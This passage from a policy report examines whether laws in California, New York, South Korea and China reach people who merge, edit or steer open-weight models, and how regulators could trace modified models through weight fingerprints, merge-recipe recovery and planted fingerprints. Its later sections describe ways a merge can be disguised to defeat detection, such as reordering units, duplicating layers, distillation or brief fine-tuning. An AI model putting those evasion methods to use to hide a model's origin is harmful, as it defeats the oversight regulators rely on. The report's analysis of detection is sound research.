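Under the same draft, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule works if one company built and ran the model. If an outsider averaged two companies' models, a court would first have to determine whose model it was. Hacker and Holweg's method of comparing the modified model with the originals would help, but the law would still have to specify whether the outsider counts as a developer.

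Anthropic's leaked draft has a lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act, but the lower threshold alone puts no duty on people who merge models. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the Act and thinks it could make blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold set by decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. The business responsible for such a system must assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life and prepare for safety incidents.

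The Korean Act counts the compute used to train the system and places the duty on an "AI business operator", a term that includes companies offering products built on somebody else's AI. A company that merged two fine-tunes of a model above the threshold and sold access to the result might therefore have duties in Korea, although it would have none in California. A company that only steered the model could also have duties in Korea, because the system's training compute would be unchanged. It is less clear whether the full duties fall on every such company or mainly on the original developer. Somebody who merges models as a hobby is probably not a business operator.

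China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide services to the public in China, including through another company's model. They have no compute threshold, and they cover a public chatbot whether or not its model has been merged or steered. They don't cover a company that uses a merged model only internally, and they may not cover a person who uploads the weights without running a service.

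China's draft export rules of October 2026 concern technology leaving the country. A rule would cover a merge made overseas only if it still applied to the Chinese parent model's weights after they became part of the new model.

### How the rules compare

The table is for cases where an outsider changes an open-weight model whose original training exceeded any compute threshold in the rule. "Covered" means somebody has duties because of the changed model, and the last column shows who or why.

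| Rule | Merge | Extrapolation | Direct edit | Steered deployment | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (law) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | The developer must have "trained" the model, with compute "the person has used" |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (law, effective January 2027) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | The developer must have "trained" a frontier model |
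| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | "Post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", or an "unmodified copy" for steering; the original developer is responsible |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (proposal, since revised) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | "Trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Whether a changed version needs its own approval |
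| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Whether the outsider is a developer |
| Anthropic's draft (proposal) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Whether the outsider is a developer |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (law) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Cumulative training compute of the system, and whether the outsider is an "AI business operator" with the full duties |
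| China, Interim Measures (in force) | Covered if public | Covered if public | Covered if public | Covered if public | Providing a generative AI service to the public in China |

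## Whether anyone can tell that a model was changed, and by whom

A regulator can enforce duties on modifiers only if it can find the modified models and connect them to the people who made them. If a model's file is on a public website, the regulator can usually work out which family the model belongs to, and sometimes the exact recipe of a merge. It can learn much less about a model on a private server. Even the one-third compute criterion is usable only if a modification is identifiable and its compute verifiable, as *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out.

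### How many derived models there are

Hugging Face is the largest public collection of open-weight models. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected records of 2,556,240 of its models on February 3, 2026. About 750,000 of the records, or 29 percent, listed a parent model.

| Declared type | Models |
|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 |
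| Fine-tunes | 243,502 |
| Quantised copies | 124,908 |
| Merges | 14,455 |

These figures are minimums, because they depend on what uploaders chose to declare. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) estimates that more than 60 percent of the site's family tree is unknown.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) searched the configuration files, tags and names of 317,133 language models for words such as "merge" and "fusion". It found 13,641 merges in data from January 2025, nearly as many as uploaders had declared on the whole site a year later, so the declared count probably misses many. However, the keyword count may be too high, because "merged" in a model's name can also mean that somebody merged an adapter into its own base model.

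More than half of those language models had no label showing how their makers had derived them. Ajibode's team used a classifier to guess the missing labels, which raised the number of family chains they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788. Such guesses are useful for statistics but would be poor evidence against a particular uploader.

Documentation also gets worse with each generation of derived models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and found family lines nearly 40 generations long. A derived model's card, the page that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's. Licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms, so a ban on dangerous uses can disappear from later models' licences.

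Popular models are not much better documented. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The models scored an average of about 20 percent for completeness of model-card information, which includes training data, limitations and safety risks. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 percent had at least one critical field missing or wrong.

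Downloads are much more concentrated than uploads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Groups that compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models have become important intermediaries between developers and users. One such group, lmstudio-community, received 16.4 percent of downloads of models created in the last year of the study. There seems to be no published figure for merges alone.

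A regulator could therefore cover a large share of ordinary use by watching a few thousand models. This would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because someone who wants a dangerous model needs to download it only once.

### Comparing weights

The most direct test of ancestry compares two models' weights position by position. One common measure is the cosine between the two lists of weights, which is about 0 for unrelated models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights so little that the cosine between a model and its fine-tuned version is close to 1.

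Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that makes this comparison without downloading whole models. It reads weights at the same fixed positions in every model. For a model with a 15-gigabyte file, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes and takes about two minutes. In one check, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

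The tool makes three other comparisons. It measures how widely the weights vary in each layer, compares the small lists of scaling values and biases, and calculates singular values, which summarise a table of weights. It then combines all four results into a probability and reports a match only if that probability is at least 90 percent.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on real models whose publishers had documented the parents. It identified the correct parent out of eight candidates in all 13 scored cases and reported no match in 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a true parent was 94 percent, and the highest for an unrelated model was 66 percent.

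This is a good result from a very small test. Even if the cases were a random sample, at 95 percent confidence 13 successes out of 13 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 21 percent, and no errors in 107 pairs would be compatible with a false-match rate of up to 2.8 percent. A false-match rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000 false matches in every million comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match and set their limits accordingly.

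### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merge of two fine-tunes stays close to their common base, so the test for the base still works. Finding out which fine-tunes went into it takes another step. In the earlier two-weight example, the base was (1.0, 2.0), the French model (1.4, 2.0), the fiction model (1.0, 2.6) and their average (1.2, 2.3). Subtracting the base from each gives:

(0.2, 0.3) = a(0.4, 0) + b(0, 0.6)

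The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which is the recipe. A real model has far more weights than unknowns, so the tool looks for the mixture that fits best. Subtracting the base matters because the parents are otherwise almost identical, so tiny errors would swamp the answer.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked this method against merges whose makers had published the settings. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For another merge, whose proportions varied by layer, its estimates for one type of weight followed the published curve almost perfectly.

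But the tool did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge. Two of its parents were very similar, and the merging method, a combination of DARE and TIES, added a lot of random noise. As a result, the improvement over the best single parent was too small to rule out an ordinary fine-tune. Lowering the limit would have identified this merge but mislabelled other models.

The method also needs a list of possible parents. When the list for one model contained its grandparents but not its true parent, the tool assigned 44 percent of the mixture to a grandparent. It correctly did not classify the result as a merge, but the percentages alone would have misled an investigator. The February count includes 243,502 fine-tunes, which make about 30 billion possible pairs, so an investigator would first have to narrow them down by family. Bin Adil and Aamir plan to have the tool suggest parents automatically but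 haven't built this yet.

The comparison fails entirely for some other changes. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so it would probably also miss other models made by duplicating layers. A distilled model can't be traced this way because it shares no weights with its teacher.

Someone hiding a merge can also reorder the units in each layer, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but defeats the direct comparisons. Reordering doesn't change the singular values, so a model that matches another only on these is suspicious. Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers thought were robust, and they don't claim to catch someone willing to retrain the model.

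### Comparing answers and planting fingerprints

An investigator without the weights can give two models the same prompts many times and measure how often they produce the same words. Bin Adil and Aamir mention PhyloLM, which builds family trees of models from their outputs alone. Similar answers are weaker evidence than similar weights, because two models may also give similar answers if they were trained on the same data or if one was trained on the other's outputs. Another method, REEF, compares internal activations. It has the best published results against attempts to disguise a model, but it requires running both models and reading their activations.

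A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release, for instance by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later test a suspect model through an ordinary chat window. If both parents of a merge come from the same fingerprinted base, the merged model should normally keep the fingerprint. If only one parent has it, averaging will probably weaken it, just as it weakens safety training. A surviving fingerprint would identify the original model but not the person who changed it.

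### When there is no file to inspect

A published merge leaves a complete set of weights that anyone can examine for years. If a company runs the same merge on its own server, outsiders can examine only the model's answers. Steering leaves even less evidence, because the weights on the server can be bit-for-bit identical to the original weights.

| Change | What an outsider can examine | What the outsider can learn |
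|---|---|---|
| Published merge | All the weights | The base, and often the mixture if the parents are on the list |
| Published direct edit | All the weights | Which weights differ from the original |
| Steering vector saved as biases | All the weights | The added or altered biases |
| Merge on a private server | Answers | A probable family |
| Steering on a private server | Answers | That the model behaves differently, but not why |

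Suppose the original model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and a company's version refuses 60 percent. A hundred test requests would be enough to show the difference, but not whether the company had steered the model, fine-tuned it or written a different system prompt. A regulator could still enforce a law based on effects, but would need evidence from inside the company to enforce one that treats steering differently from prompting.

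The most practical source of that evidence is a log. The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues records six things about a change, including how long it lasts, which would distinguish a saved merge from a vector that a company loads for one customer. A company can store a thousand steering vectors, along with the dates it used them, in 16 megabytes, so an honest company could easily keep such a log. The authorities would need an inspection or an informant to catch a dishonest one.

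### What repositories could check

Repositories could start by requiring uploaders to name the parent models and the method, then check the answers against the rest of the upload. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports that a program that extracted model names from the text of model cards found the correct base model in 54.3 percent of 2,055 cases. Almost all of these were fine-tunes, so the result is weak evidence about merges, and the check fails when an uploader leaves the names out. Ajibode and colleagues suggest scanning each model's configuration file and tags at upload and filling in missing fields automatically.

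Checking the weights would cost more, but not much more. Erfan and colleagues counted 1,145,805 models created on Hugging Face in 2025, or about 3,100 a day. At two minutes per model, five ordinary computers could keep up. A stored fingerprint takes about 1.5 megabytes, so fingerprints for all 2.9 million models in their 2026 snapshot would fit in 4.4 terabytes, about the capacity of one large hard drive. Searching for the parents of every merge would take more computing, and staff would have to handle disputed results.

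Disputes over whether one model was derived from another are likely. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on one measure of their weights, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen. The group's analysis then went offline, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun it. A repository could help by storing model fingerprints and publishing the method, so that both sides could repeat the test.

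Repositories may also be the only ones able to connect a model to a person. An ancestry test leads to an account, which may be under a false name. Longpre and colleagues counted no more than one download per user per day, so Hugging Face evidently has some way of telling users apart. An investigator could in principle look for users who downloaded all the parents of a merge shortly before it appeared. If the parents were popular, the list would be long and nearly everyone on it would be innocent, so such a search should require a court order.

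### The case against giving hosts the task

Meyers and colleagues argue that the AI Act barely addresses companies that host models. The Act's rules for distributors mainly concern AI systems, whereas these platforms usually offer models. Treating the host as a model's provider wouldn't work either, because it probably couldn't meet many of a provider's duties for a model it didn't develop. They also think it would be strange to regulate a pure repository like a commercial platform that selects what it offers. Microsoft's catalogue for businesses had about 1,700 models when they wrote, compared with millions on Hugging Face. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run such platforms, supported the project, although the paper says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

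These are good reasons not to make a repository certify that every model is safe, but much weaker reasons not to ask it to record declared parents, scan weights and pass on warnings. Meyers and colleagues themselves think platforms can usefully spread information about serious incidents and vulnerabilities.

Evasion is a more serious problem, because people with something to hide can avoid a site that scans uploads by using another site, sharing files directly or publishing only the recipe. A host that fears liability may also remove harmless models when a scan is inconclusive. Small hosts would find both the scanning and the complaints harder to manage. A sensible rule would therefore treat a scan as a reason to ask the uploader about the file, and require stronger evidence before the host removes it or names a culprit.

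### What would make duties enforceable

The current evidence supports a duty to declare a model's parents, since a repository can check many declarations with little effort. Penalties for undeclared merges would require better tests. Researchers would have to draw a random sample of public models, establish their true ancestry from training records, and run the detector without supplying the likely parents. They would need to test about 3,000 independent pairs of unrelated models and find no false matches to show with 95 percent confidence that false matches occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

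They would also have to test merges that someone had tried to disguise by reordering units, compressing the weights or fine-tuning briefly afterwards. Results on undisguised merges are weak evidence of how well a detector would catch these. A detector that caught 95 percent of ordinary merges and 20 percent of disguised ones would help keep a public register accurate, but penalties based on it would fall mostly on people who hadn't tried to hide anything.

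Researchers would have to show that they can tell a privately deployed model that has been steered or merged from an unmodified one with a different system prompt, using only the model's answers. If they can't, enforcing duties on whoever modified the model will depend on company records and the power to inspect them. A regulator can use that power against a business it has identified, but not against somebody running a merged model at home.
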